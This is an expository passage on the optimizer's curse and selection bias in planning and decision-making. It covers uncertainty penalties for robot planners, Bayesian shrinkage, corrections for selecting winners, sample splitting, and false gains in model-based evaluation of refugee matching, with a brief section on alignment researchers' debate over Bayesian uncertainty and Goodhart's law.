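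predicted gain over the alternative − model error × support distance.

The model error is the typical error in predicted value on recorded clips, excluding any part that is the same for all actions. The support distance is large if the data contain few examples of either action. If the planner picks one action outright and the two actions make up shares p and q of the data, the distance is √(1/p + 1/q).

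For example, suppose the predicted gain is 0.4 and the model error is 0.05. If the alternative makes up 90% of the data and the planner's choice 5%, the distance is 4.6 and the certificate is 0.4 − 0.23 = 0.17, so the gain exceeds the allowance for error. If the planner's choice makes up 0.5% of the data instead, the distance is 14.2 and the certificate falls to −0.31. Kim and colleagues trust a decision if its certificates against all adequately recorded actions are above a small negative tolerance.

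The certificate was tested on a simulated robot that pushes blocks across a table. Regret was scaled so that the best available action scores 0 and a random action scores 1 on average. The 22% of decisions that passed had an average regret of 0.06, compared with 0.38 for the rest. When the same number of decisions was chosen by a standard measure of video quality, the chosen decisions were worse than the rest, with a regret of 0.49 compared with 0.26. Part of the certificate's success came from separating well-trained models from badly trained ones. Its rank correlation with regret was −0.67 over all decisions, but −0.40 among decisions by the same model.

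The certificate limits trust but does not itself supply a better plan. Kim and colleagues use it to decide when to reweight the training data, when to simulate more outcomes and when to collect new clips. The table compares the regret of this method with that of penalties that lower an action's score, averaged over four sets of tasks (lower is better). The columns give the share of recorded clips in which the robot did something other than its default action.

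| Way of choosing | Regret, 5% of clips | Regret, 25% of clips |
|---|---|---|
| Planner that stays close to the recorded behaviour, no penalty | 0.257 | 0.126 |
| Average predicted value minus a multiple of its spread | 0.276 | 0.146 |
| Worst of several simulated outcomes | 0.279 | 0.146 |
| Deduction based on how often the data contain the action | 0.297 | 0.152 |
| Lower bound from an ensemble of ten models | 0.236 | 0.127 |
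| Kim and colleagues' method | 0.178 | 0.107 |

No single-model penalty did better than the unpenalized planner, which already favoured common actions. The penalty based on data counts did worst, so measuring coverage instead of confidence is not enough. The best-performing method also changes the model and its predictions.

Coverage also determined whether a larger search helped. When 5% of clips showed other actions, scoring 128 candidates instead of 16 cut the standard model's regret from 0.45 to 0.30, but when only 0.5% did, regret went from 0.75 to 0.77. Kim and colleagues' method therefore adds candidates only where the data support them. However, the method was tested on choosing a single action for a whole video, and estimating coverage for long sequences of actions would be much harder.

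### How hard to search when only the spread of error is known

A penalty requires an error estimate for every plan. Bakshi and Bose worked out a rule that needs only σ, the spread of the errors across the planner's current batch of N plans. The rule limits how strongly the planner favours high scores overall, rather than lowering the scores of particular plans.

Let wᵢ be the weight of plan i divided by the weight it would have if all plans counted equally. The distance that the search has moved is

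s = √(average of (wᵢ − 1)²).

It is 0 if all plans have equal weight, and √(N/m − 1) if the best m plans share the weight equally. For 256 plans, it is 1.7 if the best 64 share the weight and 16 if the single best plan has all of it. The earlier worst-case calculation for hard search covers the single-plan case.

The predicted gain is the weighted average score minus the plain average. The true gain can be smaller by at most σ × s. The shortfall is the average product of two quantities, the extra weight wᵢ − 1 and the amount by which a plan's error exceeds the average error, and such an average cannot exceed the product of their spreads. The shortfall is largest when the model overrates each plan in proportion to its extra weight. Against every possible arrangement of errors, the planner can therefore guarantee

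predicted gain − σ × s.

The table shows this trade-off for 256 plans with normally distributed scores. All figures are in units of the scores' standard deviation, and σ is 0.5.

| Plans that receive weight | Predicted gain | Largest possible shortfall | Guaranteed gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best plan only | 2.8 | 8.0 | −5.2 |
| Best 16, equally | 2.0 | 1.9 | 0.0 |
| Best 64, equally | 1.3 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
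| Best 40%, with more weight on higher scores | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| All 256, equally | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Bakshi and Bose prove which weights give the highest guarantee. If σ is at least as large as the spread of the scores, no weighting guarantees a gain, and the planner should not search. If σ is smaller, the best weights are

wᵢ = max(0, (scoreᵢ − c)/λ),

where c is a cutoff that makes the weights average 1, and λ sets how hard the planner searches. It should lower λ until λ × s = σ and then stop. The product λ × s is the predicted gain from moving one unit further, and σ is the amount that this puts at risk. The fourth row of the table follows this rule.

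When Bakshi and Bose supplied the true value of σ, the rule did no worse than equal weights at any of 2,042 test states. Hard search gained more on average in 10 of 13 settings, but had a large loss at its worst state in each. A robot that replans after every action passes through many states, so it is likely to reach some states where hard search does badly.

σ is unknown on a real robot, so Bakshi and Bose estimate it. They have someone rank the two plans in each of 100 pairs of the planner's candidates, then count the pairs that the scorer puts in the same order. If a is the share of pairs that match, the estimated correlation between scores and true returns is ρ = sin(π(a − ½)), and σ is √(1 − ρ²) times the spread of the scores. With 75 matching pairs, ρ is 0.71 and σ is 0.71 times the spread. With 50 or fewer matching pairs, the planner does not search.

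The next table gives the results when a program that knew the true returns ranked the pairs. The settings are the same as in the earlier experiments, and higher returns are better.

| Task and source of the scorer's training comparisons | Cloned policy alone | Average of all plans, no search | Calibrated rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, crowd | 412 | 233 | 357 |
| Hopper, crowd | 502 | 418 | 539 |
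| Drawer, 500 by program | 898 | 852 | 840 |
| Drawer, 300 by a person | 898 | 852 | 852 |
| Plate, 500 by program | 1,111 | 1,051 | 959 |

The rule prevented the collapses that hard search had caused. The robot opened the drawer and slid the plate in every run, and kept 86% to 94% of the cloned policy's return on those tasks. But on the arm tasks in the table, the rule did no better than averaging all 256 plans and ignoring their scores, and it beat the cloned policy only on Hopper. Its main benefit was to keep the planner from relying on a scorer when the scorer was bad. On the window-opening task, where even hard search helps, this caution reduced the robot's gain.

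The outcome also depends on who ranks the pairs. Bakshi and Bose each ranked 100 pairs for the drawer scorer that one of them had trained. The robot opened the drawer in only five of ten runs using the rankings of the person who had trained the scorer, but in all ten using the other person's. Both called about 70% of the pairs ties, which made the scorer look better than it was because the remaining pairs were the easy ones. Correcting for ties raised the first result to ten out of ten as well, but no correction can reveal a mistake that the scorer and the person checking it share.

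Limiting search gives a worse result wherever harder search would have helped. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) optimized policies for an imperfect reward in 30,400 tests on small simulated environments. In 19.3% of the tests, harder optimization at some point lowered the true reward. They derive a stopping point that provably avoids this drop. In the other tests the true reward never dropped, so stopping early out of caution could not have raised it and might have left it lower.

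### Plans whose uncertainty is underestimated

A general objection to uncertainty penalties is that the penalty is itself an estimate, so selection will favour plans for which it is too small. Subtracting a penalty shifts the search from plans with large errors to plans whose errors are large compared with their penalties.

In a simple example, a planner chooses among 10,000 equally good plans. The errors in its value estimates have a standard deviation of 1 for 9,900 plans and 10 for the other 100. If the planner subtracts four times the correct standard deviation from each estimate, it will almost never choose one of the 100 noisy plans. If it uses a standard deviation of 1 for every plan, the penalty doesn't change the ranking, so the planner picks a noisy plan and overestimates its value by about 25. If it uses 1 for ten of the noisy plans and the correct standard deviation for every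 other plan, 99.9% of the penalties are right. But the planner still nearly always picks one of those ten and overestimates its value by about 15, so the penalties remove less than half of the overestimate.

Real uncertainty estimates have such gaps. Bakshi and Bose found that disagreement among five scorers understated the spread of their errors by a factor of up to 2.8, because scorers trained on the same comparisons share mistakes. On the drawer task, subtracting the disagreement from the average score raised the return from 504 to 801 when the comparisons were programmed. With human comparisons, the same penalty left the drawer shut in nine of ten runs. Bakshi and Bose think the planner reached states on which the scorers disagreed in the first case, but followed errors on which they agreed in the second. Staying near the training data does not remove every such error either because,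 as Pham and Bera point out, a search can concentrate on favourable errors even when some of the resulting plans stay within the range of the data.

The objection does not apply if each plan's penalty is an upper limit on its error, because the guarantee given above then holds for any amount of search. The difficulty is finding such penalties. A penalty that is right for typical plans may be too small for others, and one that is large enough for every plan may rule out nearly everything except the recorded behaviour.

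Bakshi and Bose's limit on search is a partial answer. It assumes the worst possible arrangement of errors for a given σ, so nobody needs to know which plans are overrated. But underestimating σ can undo the protection. In the example with 256 plans, if σ is taken to be 0.3 of the scores' spread, the rule guarantees a gain of 1.0. If σ is really 0.84 of the spread, 2.8 times as large, the same weights could bring a loss of 0.5.

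The remaining response is to measure errors on the plans that the search favours. The 100 ranked pairs partly do this, since they come from the planner's own candidates. However, Bakshi and Bose collected them in states that the cloned policy visits. Hard search led the robot to other states, where the scorer usually ranked plans less well. One calibration also covers many states with different errors, so Bakshi and Bose describe the rule as an empirical safeguard, not a certificate for each decision.

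## Correcting an estimate for having been selected

Smith and Winkler's remedy, which Luke Muehlhauser quotes in the essay *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, combines each estimate with what the analyst believed beforehand. The analyst starts with a prior, a probability distribution for the true values of such projects, and an error model, which describes how far estimates tend to miss. The analyst then applies Bayes' rule to each estimate to get a posterior, the updated distribution for that project's true value. The firm picks the project with the highest posterior mean instead of the highest raw estimate.

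If the prior and the errors are both normal, the posterior mean has a simple form. Let m be the mean of the prior, τ its standard deviation, and σ the standard deviation of the error. Then

posterior mean = m + w × (estimate − m), where w = τ² / (τ² + σ²).

Cook (2026), in *Posterior mean*, writes the same result as an average of the prior mean and the observation, each weighted by its precision (1 divided by its variance). An estimate with a large error variance therefore moves most of the way back to the prior mean.

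In the earlier example, the rough estimate was 12 and the careful estimate was 10. If similar projects are worth 5 on average, with a standard deviation of 3, and the error has a standard deviation of 4 for the rough estimate and 1 for the careful one, the posterior means are 7.5 and 9.5 respectively. The firm should therefore take the project with the lower estimate.

Shrinkage raises estimates that lie below the prior mean, so it differs from a penalty. Firms seldom notice those cases. Rasmusen (1992) points out that projects with unusually bad estimates also tend to be closer to average than they look, but that firms would reject them anyway.

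### Several estimates at once

When errors or true values are correlated, one project's estimate is also evidence about another. Write the estimates as a list v and the prior means as a list m. Let S be the table of variances and covariances of the true values, and E the same table for the errors. In matrix notation,

posterior means = m + S(S + E)⁻¹(v − m).

Suppose that in the earlier example of a robot that might overrate all pushes from the left, every plan has a prior mean of 0, and true values and errors each have a standard deviation of 1. Two pushes from the left get estimates of 2, and one push from the right gets 1.5. If all errors are independent, the posterior means are 1, 1 and 0.75, so the robot should push from the left. If the two left pushes have exactly the same error, their posterior means fall to 0.67, because two high estimates are then more likely to reflect one mistake.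 The robot should then push from the right, which still has a posterior mean of 0.75.

With normal distributions, the correction changes the forecast but not the ranking if all options have the same prior mean, the same variance in true value and the same error variance, and if the correlations are the same for every pair. The ranking can change if the error variances or prior means differ, or if some options share errors that others don't.

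### Why the corrected forecasts are right on average

An option's posterior mean is the average of its true value given all the estimates. The choice depends only on the estimates, so once they are known, the choice is fixed, and the average true value of the chosen option is its posterior mean. Averaging over all the estimates that could have come up gives

average of [posterior mean(chosen) − true(chosen)] = 0.

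A raw estimate is unbiased given the true values, which the firm never knows, whereas a posterior mean is unbiased given the estimates, which the firm knows when it chooses. Smith and Winkler call this proper conditioning. The argument holds for a list of any length and for searches in which early scores guide later tries, as long as the posterior accounts for everything the search has used. If the prior and error model are right, the chosen plan will do as well on average as its posterior mean predicts, however extensive the search.

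The corrected forecast of the winner is right on average over projects drawn from the firm's prior, but it can be biased over repeated studies of the same projects. If three projects are all worth 0, and the firm's prior and errors both have a standard deviation of 1, the corrected forecast is on average 0.42 too high. If the projects are worth −3, 0 and 3, it is about 1.4 too low. These errors cancel out only if such sets of projects turn up as often as the prior implies.

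One way to get a realistic prior is to use a hierarchical model, which estimates the prior's mean and spread from the whole set of estimates. If 30 estimates have a variance of 13 and their errors have a variance of 4, the true values have a variance of about 9. Gelman notes in *The optimizer's curse* that Smith and Winkler's paper uses such a model, as does a 2007 paper he wrote with Erwann Rogard and Hao Lu. Smith and Winkler studied a single choice among many options, while Gelman and colleagues studied a decision tree with many two-way choices. Circumstances determine which choice arises, and the tree's value is an average over those circumstances. If the two options in each choice are equally good and their estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1, the better-looking option is overestimated by 0.56 on average. Averaging over a thousand circumstances does not remove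 this bias, because every choice contributes to it. A plan that specifies what a robot should do in each situation has the same structure as this decision tree.

### Correcting for the winner without a prior

Frequentist statisticians avoid using a prior by treating the true values as fixed and correcting for the way the winner was picked. An option wins only if its estimate exceeds the runner-up's, so if errors are normal and independent, the winner's estimate follows a normal distribution cut off below the runner-up's estimate. The corrected estimate in *Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2023) is the true value for which the observed estimate would be the median of that distribution. Whichever option wins, the corrected estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low.

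The size of the correction depends on the lead. The table gives both in standard deviations of the error.

| Winner's lead over the runner-up | Amount to subtract from the winner's estimate |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.1 |
| 0.2 | 3.3 |
| 0.1 | 6.8 |

A clear winner's estimate needs little correction. In a close race, the winner's estimate lies just above the cutoff for selection, which would be typical only if the true value were much lower. The estimate is weak evidence of how much lower, so the confidence interval becomes extremely wide.

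In JOBSTART, a trial of job training at 13 American sites, one centre in San Jose appeared to raise earnings by more than $6,500 over two years. When the government tried the centre's programme at 12 other sites, the estimated effect was −$1,135. In simulations based on the trial, the winning site's effect was overestimated nearly 90% of the time. But San Jose's lead was so large that correcting for selection changed its estimate by at most $3, so selection doesn't explain the failure to reproduce the result.

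In the other application, Andrews and colleagues picked neighbourhoods in 50 American regions by how well children from poor families had done there. In the raw estimates, growing up in the selected neighbourhoods was associated with an adult income 12.25 percentile points higher than growing up in the neighbourhoods where families with housing vouchers lived. The correction reduced this difference to 8.19 points and increased the average width of the confidence intervals from 1.13 points to 21.46.

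Andrews and colleagues therefore recommend a hybrid for most purposes. It first finds a range that contains the winner's true value with at least 99.5% probability, then applies the correction within that range. The hybrid gave 10.27 points and intervals 3.58 points wide, but its guarantee holds on average over all possible winners rather than for each particular winner.

A planner is usually in the unfavourable situation. Among a million equally good plans with independent errors, the best score leads the next by only about 0.2 standard deviations on average. The lead can be even smaller in a late round of CEM, which compares variations of nearly the same plan. Using the runner-up's score as the cutoff also assumes selection from a fixed list, whereas CEM's winner depends on the scores in every earlier round.

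Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity*, handle near-ties by making the choice partly random. They pick each option with a probability proportional to e^(score/temperature), the same expression that MPPI uses for its weights. Because they set these probabilities, they know exactly how the choice depended on the estimates and can correct for it. If the temperature is q divided by the natural logarithm of the number of options, the chosen score falls short of the best one by at most q on average, where the scores, q and the temperature are all measured in units of the scores' spread. For a million options and a q of 0.5, the temperature is 0.036. In one of their tests, an older conditional method produced intervals nearly six times as long as theirs.

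MPPI cannot simply adopt this correction, because it executes a weighted average of plans rather than one plan drawn at random. The correction also requires knowing how the estimates would vary if someone collected the data again, which an experiment provides but a single trained world model does not.

### Shrinkage in A/B tests

Technology companies test product changes on random groups of users, launch the winners, and then want to know how much they have gained. The longer version of *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) explains that they also add up the effects of launched changes to decide where to invest. Chance errors partly cancel in such a sum, but the bias from selection accumulates.

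The shorter version of *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues, 2025) shows when the posterior needs no further correction. If a company tests many different changes, whose true effects are drawn from the prior, and launches those that pass a threshold, it can use the ordinary posterior. If it tests one change repeatedly and keeps only the tests that pass, it must also model the selection, because the true effect is the same in every test.

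Their method gives each experiment its own shrinkage factor as well as a common one. A normal prior with a single spread would pull a truly exceptional result too far toward the average, so the individual factor lets the prior be wider for that experiment. They compared the forecasts with replications of 167 experiments at Meta. The average absolute error was 1.280 thousandths for raw estimates, 1.121 for common shrinkage and 1.012 for the new method, which is 21% lower than for raw estimates. The raw estimates' 90% intervals already contained 92% of results, so the improvement was in the point estimates.

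Correction can also make decisions harder. Berman and colleagues point out that removing bias often makes an estimate more variable. A company that requires proof that a new version beats a well-tested old one may then be unable to get it, even if the new version is better.

### A prior from outside the model

Shrinking a planner's predictions requires a prior for the values of plans, and this prior can't come from the scores alone. If the true values and the errors are uncorrelated, the variance of the scores is the sum of their variances. Someone who underestimates the variance of the errors and fits the prior to the scores will therefore mistake some of the error for real differences between plans.

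Suppose the true values and errors are independent and normal, with standard deviations of 1 and 3. The correct weight is 1/(1 + 9), so the planner should keep a tenth of each score's distance from the average. Now suppose the planner assumes that the errors have a standard deviation of 1. With the right prior, it keeps half. If it instead fits the prior to a large number of scores, it finds a variance of 10, subtracts 1 for error, and estimates the variance of the true values as 9, so it keeps nine tenths. The table shows the expected disappointment in each case.

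| Number of options | No correction | Error understated, right prior | Error understated, prior fitted to the scores | True value of the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.41 | 1.07 | 2.14 | 0.27 |
| 30 | 5.81 | 2.58 | 5.17 | 0.65 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.84 | 6.15 | 12.30 | 1.54 |

With the right prior, the faulty correction still removes more than half of the disappointment, however long the list is. But the remaining disappointment grows from 1.07 to 6.15 as the list grows from 3 options to a million, so a mistake that a firm might overlook is serious for a planner. Using the prior fitted to the scores removes hardly any of the disappointment.

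The planner makes the same choice in every column because it misjudges every plan's error equally. If only one plan in a hundred has the larger error and the planner treats all million plans alike, it nearly always picks one with the larger error. That plan is worth 1.2 on average, while the plan with the highest estimate among the others is worth 3.4.

Recorded results could supply an outside prior, but they cover plans that people or earlier programs tried, and a search may invent different ones. Even a prior based on plenty of relevant data can have the wrong shape. Andrews and colleagues also used the neighbourhood data to test the common practice of fitting a normal prior to all the estimates. This reduced the bias, but the 95% intervals contained the true value between 1% and a little over 80% of the time, depending on the region. They contained it less often, on average, where the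 normal shape fitted badly.

### A prior over worlds

A designer can use a prior over environments instead of a prior over plans. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses recorded data to turn such a prior into a posterior over possible world models. A plan's posterior mean is its average value across those models. Because each model gives a value for every plan, this approach also determines how the plans' errors are correlated, so the designer doesn't have to write down the matrix E.

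Suppose a robot can take a familiar route worth 5 or try a shortcut. Models with a combined probability of 60% predict that the shortcut is open and worth 10. The others predict that it is blocked and that trying it is worth −4. A planner that uses only the most probable model takes the shortcut, expecting 10. A Bayesian planner takes the familiar route, because the shortcut's average value over all the models is only 4.4. If the robot can first look down the shortcut, and looking lowers the value of either route by 1, it should look. It can then take the shortcut if it is open, for 9, and the familiar route otherwise, for 4, which averages 7. A rule for choosing actions can therefore use what the robot learns on the way, which a list of corrected scores can't do.

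The exact posterior is impractical to compute for realistic models. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* describes an earlier method that substitutes an ensemble of learned value estimates, but this does not remove errors that all the members share.

### How errors vary together and how large they can get

Applying shrinkage to separate scores also requires knowing how much of the error the plans share. A formula named after the statistician Maurice Tweedie seems to make this easy, because it needs no explicit prior:

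posterior mean = estimate + σ² × slope of ln f at the estimate,

where f is the density of all the estimates. Above the bulk of the estimates, f is falling, so the slope is negative and the estimate moves down. Hawinkel (2025) warns that the formula fails when the estimates depend on the same data, because ln f then looks too steep.

A planner would run into this problem with any large shared error. Suppose that true values and errors both have a standard deviation of 1, and that the errors of different plans have a correlation of 0.9. Within one decision, the shared error moves all the scores together, so their variance is 1.1 instead of 2. Using the total error variance in Tweedie's formula keeps only 9% of each score's distance from the average. The right figure is 91%, because only a tenth of the error variance comes from errors that differ between plans. A planner that knows the total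 size of a model's errors but not how much of the error is shared can therefore dismiss real differences between plans when it corrects their scores.

The shape of the error distribution matters most for extreme scores. *AISC team report*, by participants in a 2023 research programme on AI safety, works through cases in which each option's error has its own unknown spread. The expected true value in these cases falls back toward the prior mean at very high scores, as it does in Kwa and colleagues' result for heavy-tailed errors.

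A simpler case shows the size of this effect. True values have a standard deviation of 1. The error has a standard deviation of 1 for 99% of plans and 10 for the other 1%, and nobody knows which plans are in the 1%.

| Score | Expected true value if every error had a standard deviation of 1 | Correct expected true value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 0.3 |
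| 8 | 4.0 | 0.1 |

A plan with a score of 8 almost certainly has one of the large errors. The best choice from a long list is a plan with a score of about 4.3, even though the planner had no prior information that distinguished the plans. Simple shrinkage would instead keep the ranking and pick the plan with the highest score. The two columns nearly agree for scores up to 4, so a test on typical plans would barely reveal the mistake.

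### Whether Bayesian uncertainty solves the problem

Muehlhauser calls Smith and Winkler's solution straightforward in principle, but readers of the essay asked where the prior should come from. One commented that the problem becomes serious when there are very many options and they have been explored only sparsely, as in optimizing a neural network.

Stuart Armstrong, an AI alignment researcher, has made a similar case about goals rather than predictions. If an AI is uncertain which of several goals people want it to pursue, it should weigh them all by their probability. Armstrong argues that the problem disappears if the AI properly accounts for all of its uncertainty. In both cases, the planner maximizes an average over hypotheses, any of which may be wrong.

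Abram Demski, who works on the theory of rational agents, once held this view but withdrew it in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*. Demski argues that a weighted average of several faulty guides is also faulty, and may be about as unsafe under a hard enough search. The Bayesian guarantees usually assume realizability, meaning that one of the hypotheses being considered is true. If all of a robot's candidate models assume that a table is equally slippery everywhere, no weighting of them will predict what happens on an oily patch.

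Demski adds that a true hypothesis on the list can still be outweighed by the others. Suppose the AI gives the true goal a probability of 30%, and an outcome is worth −20 by that goal and +10 by each of the others. The outcome's average value is +1, so the AI prefers it to an outcome worth 0 by every goal.

Someone could instead calibrate forecasts by checking them against results and adjusting them until they are right on average. Demski accepts that this does much to prevent predictable disappointment. But calibration depends on experience, and extreme scores are rare. A test of 1,000 randomly chosen plans has only about one chance in a thousand of including a plan that scores as high as the best of a million.

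Armstrong agreed in the comments that realizability is necessary. In Armstrong's work, a fixed procedure defines the goal people want, and the set of candidates is meant to be large enough to include whatever the procedure produces. Armstrong also argued, in response to the example of the sacrificed goal, that if the true goal involves steep losses when something important is missing, and the AI knows this, the average will reflect those losses and the AI will avoid them. Demski agreed that such knowledge helps, but doubted that a designer can count on having a large enough set of hypotheses.

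Charlie Steiner, another writer on alignment, considers models that fit curves to data. The plausible curves agree near the data and diverge far from it, so nobody has to add the unequal uncertainty by hand. Correcting for selection then sensibly favors staying close to the data. Suppose a familiar plan has a score of 2 and an error of 0.5, and a strange plan has a score of 5 and an error of 3. With a prior mean of 0 and a spread of 1, the posterior means are 1.6 and 0.5, so the planner picks the familiar plan.

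If the curves agree too much and the planner estimates the strange plan's error as 1, that plan's posterior mean becomes 2.5 and the planner chooses it. Steiner's argument therefore works only if the disagreement grows as fast as the real error. Bakshi and Bose's scorers did not meet this condition, because their disagreement understated their errors.

Nobody in this exchange disputes the proof that correct beliefs lead to zero average disappointment, but they disagree about realizability. In particular, they disagree about whether a designer can include a hypothesis that is right about the plans a hard search will find. According to *AISC team report*, if the designer can't, the planner maximizes an estimate of the posterior mean that has its own errors, and selection favours those errors as before. The report's contributors hope that the new gap is smaller than the original one, but don't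 expect further layers of Bayesian uncertainty to close it.

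## Checking the chosen plan with a second estimate

A firm can use a posterior mean to correct the estimate that decided its choice, but this requires a prior and a description of the errors. It needs neither if it gets a second estimate of the chosen option. This second estimate must be unbiased for every option, and its errors must be independent of everything that influenced the choice.

One way to get such an estimate is sample splitting. The analyst divides the data at random into halves A and B, picks the option c with the highest estimate from A, and forecasts its value from B. Whichever option c turns out to be,

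average of [estimate from B(c) − true(c)] = 0.

The data in B weren't used to pick c, so B's errors for c average zero, as they would for an option named in advance. In the example of the three worthless projects, each half of the data gives errors with a standard deviation of 1.41 instead of 1. The winner's estimate from A averages 1.20, while its estimate from B averages 0, its true value. The argument holds for a list of any length, for heavy-tailed errors with a mean of zero, and for a search in which early scores guide later tries, as long as the search never uses B.

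Saving half the data for a second estimate makes the choice worse. When the three projects are worth −1, 0 and +1, a firm that chooses with half its data picks the best one 63% of the time instead of 73%, and its picks are worth 0.53 on average instead of 0.68. If the firm can afford another study, it does better to choose with all its data and then run the new study on the winner alone.

### Splitting the data from a test of a few options

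Cross-fitting recovers some of the lost precision. The analyst picks an option with A and evaluates it with B, then swaps the halves and averages the two results. The two picks may differ, so the average estimates the value of a choice based on half the data, which is 0.53 in the example. A choice based on all the data is worth 0.68, so a firm that chooses that way and forecasts by cross-fitting is slightly too pessimistic.

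Berman and colleagues compared cross-fitting with other corrections in simulated tests of two product versions on 20 to 100 people. When the versions were equally or almost equally good, cross-fitting gave the least biased forecasts for the chosen version. When they differed by 0.8 standard deviations of individual outcomes, the raw estimate was the best forecast, because the better version nearly always won and there was little bias to remove. Cross-fitting also makes forecasts more variable, and shrinkage and resampling methods often had smaller squared errors.

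A further simulation imitated tests on a commercial platform, with 2 to 10 versions and 5,700 visitors. About 82% of the versions had no effect. Cross-fitting had the least bias when there were few versions, but its advantage over shrinkage and resampling disappeared as the number grew.

None of this justifies choosing with half the data. If 50 people try each version and the versions differ by 0.2 standard deviations, the chance of adopting the worse one is 16% with all the data and 24% with half of it.

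In such tests, the average outcome of a randomly selected group is an unbiased estimate of a version's value. A model's predictions of outcomes nobody has observed may be biased, and sample splitting can then fail.

### Model-based evaluation

Companies and public agencies use models to tailor decisions to individuals, such as which discount to offer or which treatment to give. Their records show how each person fared under the old decision but not how they would have fared under a new rule. Model-based evaluation fills this gap with a model's predictions. Model-free evaluation uses only the people for whom the old decision happened to match the new rule. Its standard form, inverse probability weighting, weights each of these people by the inverse of the chance of their old decision, so someone whose decision had a 2% chance counts as 50 people. The result is right on average if the chances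 are known and the rule was made without these people's data, but it depends on only a few people when there are many possible decisions.

Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, surveyed how researchers evaluate such rules. A keyword search of ten years of *Management Science* found 875 papers. A language model narrowed these to 111, and a full reading left 55 that estimated a model, used it to improve a decision and reported the improvement. Fifty-three of the 55 used model-based evaluation, and 35 of those evaluated the decisions with the same model that had picked them. Only nine gave a confidence interval for the improvement, and none of them accounted for selection.

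Many of the papers gave no reason to trust the reported gains. Bastani and colleagues group the reasons that others gave into four:

- The model is accurate (25 papers), stable when refitted to other samples (19) or well calibrated (7).
- The recorded decisions were random, so differences in outcomes reflect the decisions and not the people.
- The type of model is flexible enough to represent the truth.
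- One model picks the decisions and another, trained on separate data, evaluates them (4 papers).

Together these reasons look convincing. A flexible model trained on random decisions should have errors that average out, and a second model trained on other data should not repeat the accidents that misled the first. Bastani and colleagues agree that this would remove the curse that Smith and Winkler described. It fails if the predictions are biased for some combinations of person and decision, because

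expected reported value = true value of the rule + average bias of the second model on the decisions the rule makes.

Separate data make the second model's random errors independent of the rule, but they don't remove its bias. If both models overrate the same decisions, the first model's rule favours those decisions and the second model confirms them. (Such a common error is not a shared error in the sense used so far, since it differs between options and can change which one wins.)

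### How models trained on separate data come to agree on a mistake

Bastani and colleagues construct two cases in which this happens. In one, the model has the wrong form. Suppose the benefit of a drug rises steadily from 0 at no dose to 100 at 99% of the maximum dose, then drops to 0 at the maximum. An analyst with unlimited data on random doses fits a straight line that starts at zero. The line accounts for 96% of the variation in benefit. The analyst therefore chooses the maximum dose, with a predicted benefit of 99.5, but the patient gets none. A colleague with an equally large separate sample fits the same line and confirms the forecast.

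A cliff like this is unusual in a single dimension. Bastani and colleagues argue that realistic problems involve many characteristics per person, so there are many more rare combinations where a simple model can be wrong without losing much overall accuracy.

In the other case, the model has the right form, and the bias comes from regularization, which penalizes large effects to keep the model from fitting noise. Suppose an agency places refugees in a large or a small city. The refugees' scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and each refugee's prospects are 10 times their score in either city, so no placement can improve the average prospects.

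Nearly all the refugees in the records went to the large city, so the data hardly show whether the score matters in both cities or only in the large one. Without a penalty, the estimates of the two effects would be unbiased but would vary wildly from sample to sample. Ridge regression, which penalizes the squares of the effects, assigns an effect of 5 to the score in both cities and another 5 in the large city only.

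The model is right about the large city, where nearly all the data come from. For a refugee with a score of −1, it correctly predicts −10 in the large city, but it predicts −5 in the small city, where the true value is also −10. The rule therefore sends everyone with a negative score to the small city, and the model predicts an average gain of 2 when the true gain is 0. A model trained on fresh data splits the effect in almost the same way, so it also predicts a gain of about 2.

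In the proof, the prediction error can shrink to zero as the data grow while the false gain remains, because placements in the small city become rarer and rarer. If their share stayed fixed, enough data would correct the mistake, as Bastani and colleagues acknowledge.

### Refugee matching without any possible gain

The two-city example simplifies the real problem of deciding where to place refugees. Kirk Bansak, Jens Hainmueller and five co-authors proposed in 2018 that resettlement agencies place refugees where a model predicts the best chance of a job. Narges Ahani and colleagues made a similar proposal in 2021. Both groups used models to evaluate their proposals and reported employment gains ranging from 22% to 75%. Several countries have since used such methods to place thousands of people.

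Bastani and colleagues simulated the American setting of the 2018 study, with 43 locations of limited capacity and a realistic mix of refugees by age, education, origin and other characteristics. Each refugee's chance of a job was the sum of a personal part and a part that depended on the location. When all locations are full, every placement therefore gives the same expected employment, because if two refugees swap locations, one loses exactly what the other gains.

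Each simulation trained a model on data from 33,000 refugees and used it to place 1,000 new ones. The false gains were around 60% with the type of model used in 2018, which fits many small decision trees one after another. They were smaller with a regression that sets weak effects to zero and with a type of random forest designed to reduce bias. Bastani and colleagues warn against ranking the models by this result, because the order was different in other versions of the simulation.

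Another check used 250 models, each retrained on a random resample of the training data, to evaluate the same placement. The false gain was at least as large as before with the regression, and smaller but still large with the boosted trees. With the random forest it nearly disappeared, although it persisted in other versions of the simulation.

Inverse probability weighting was right on average but too imprecise to help. If the 43 locations were equally large, only about 23 of the 1,000 refugees would by chance have gone where the new rule sends them, and an employment rate based on 23 people is uncertain by about 10 percentage points. Bastani and colleagues consider this amount of data the most dangerous, because it is enough to fit a model that looks accurate and stable but too little for a model-free check that could contradict the model.

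The simulation proves that a proposal can pass all the usual checks even when there is nothing to gain. It does not show how many of the 53 papers report false gains, and Bastani and colleagues say that the refugee proposals may work.

### The reply from the refugee researchers

Before publishing, Bastani and colleagues sent their criticism to both groups. Bansak, Paulson and colleagues (2026) responded in *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices* with estimates that do not rely on the model alone. They could do this because the agency had placed refugees without regard to their expected success in each location, and its records show how often it used each location.

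They used inverse probability weighting and a combined method that starts from the model's predictions and corrects them. For each refugee who happened to go where the new rule would send them, it adds

(actual outcome − predicted outcome) / chance of that placement.

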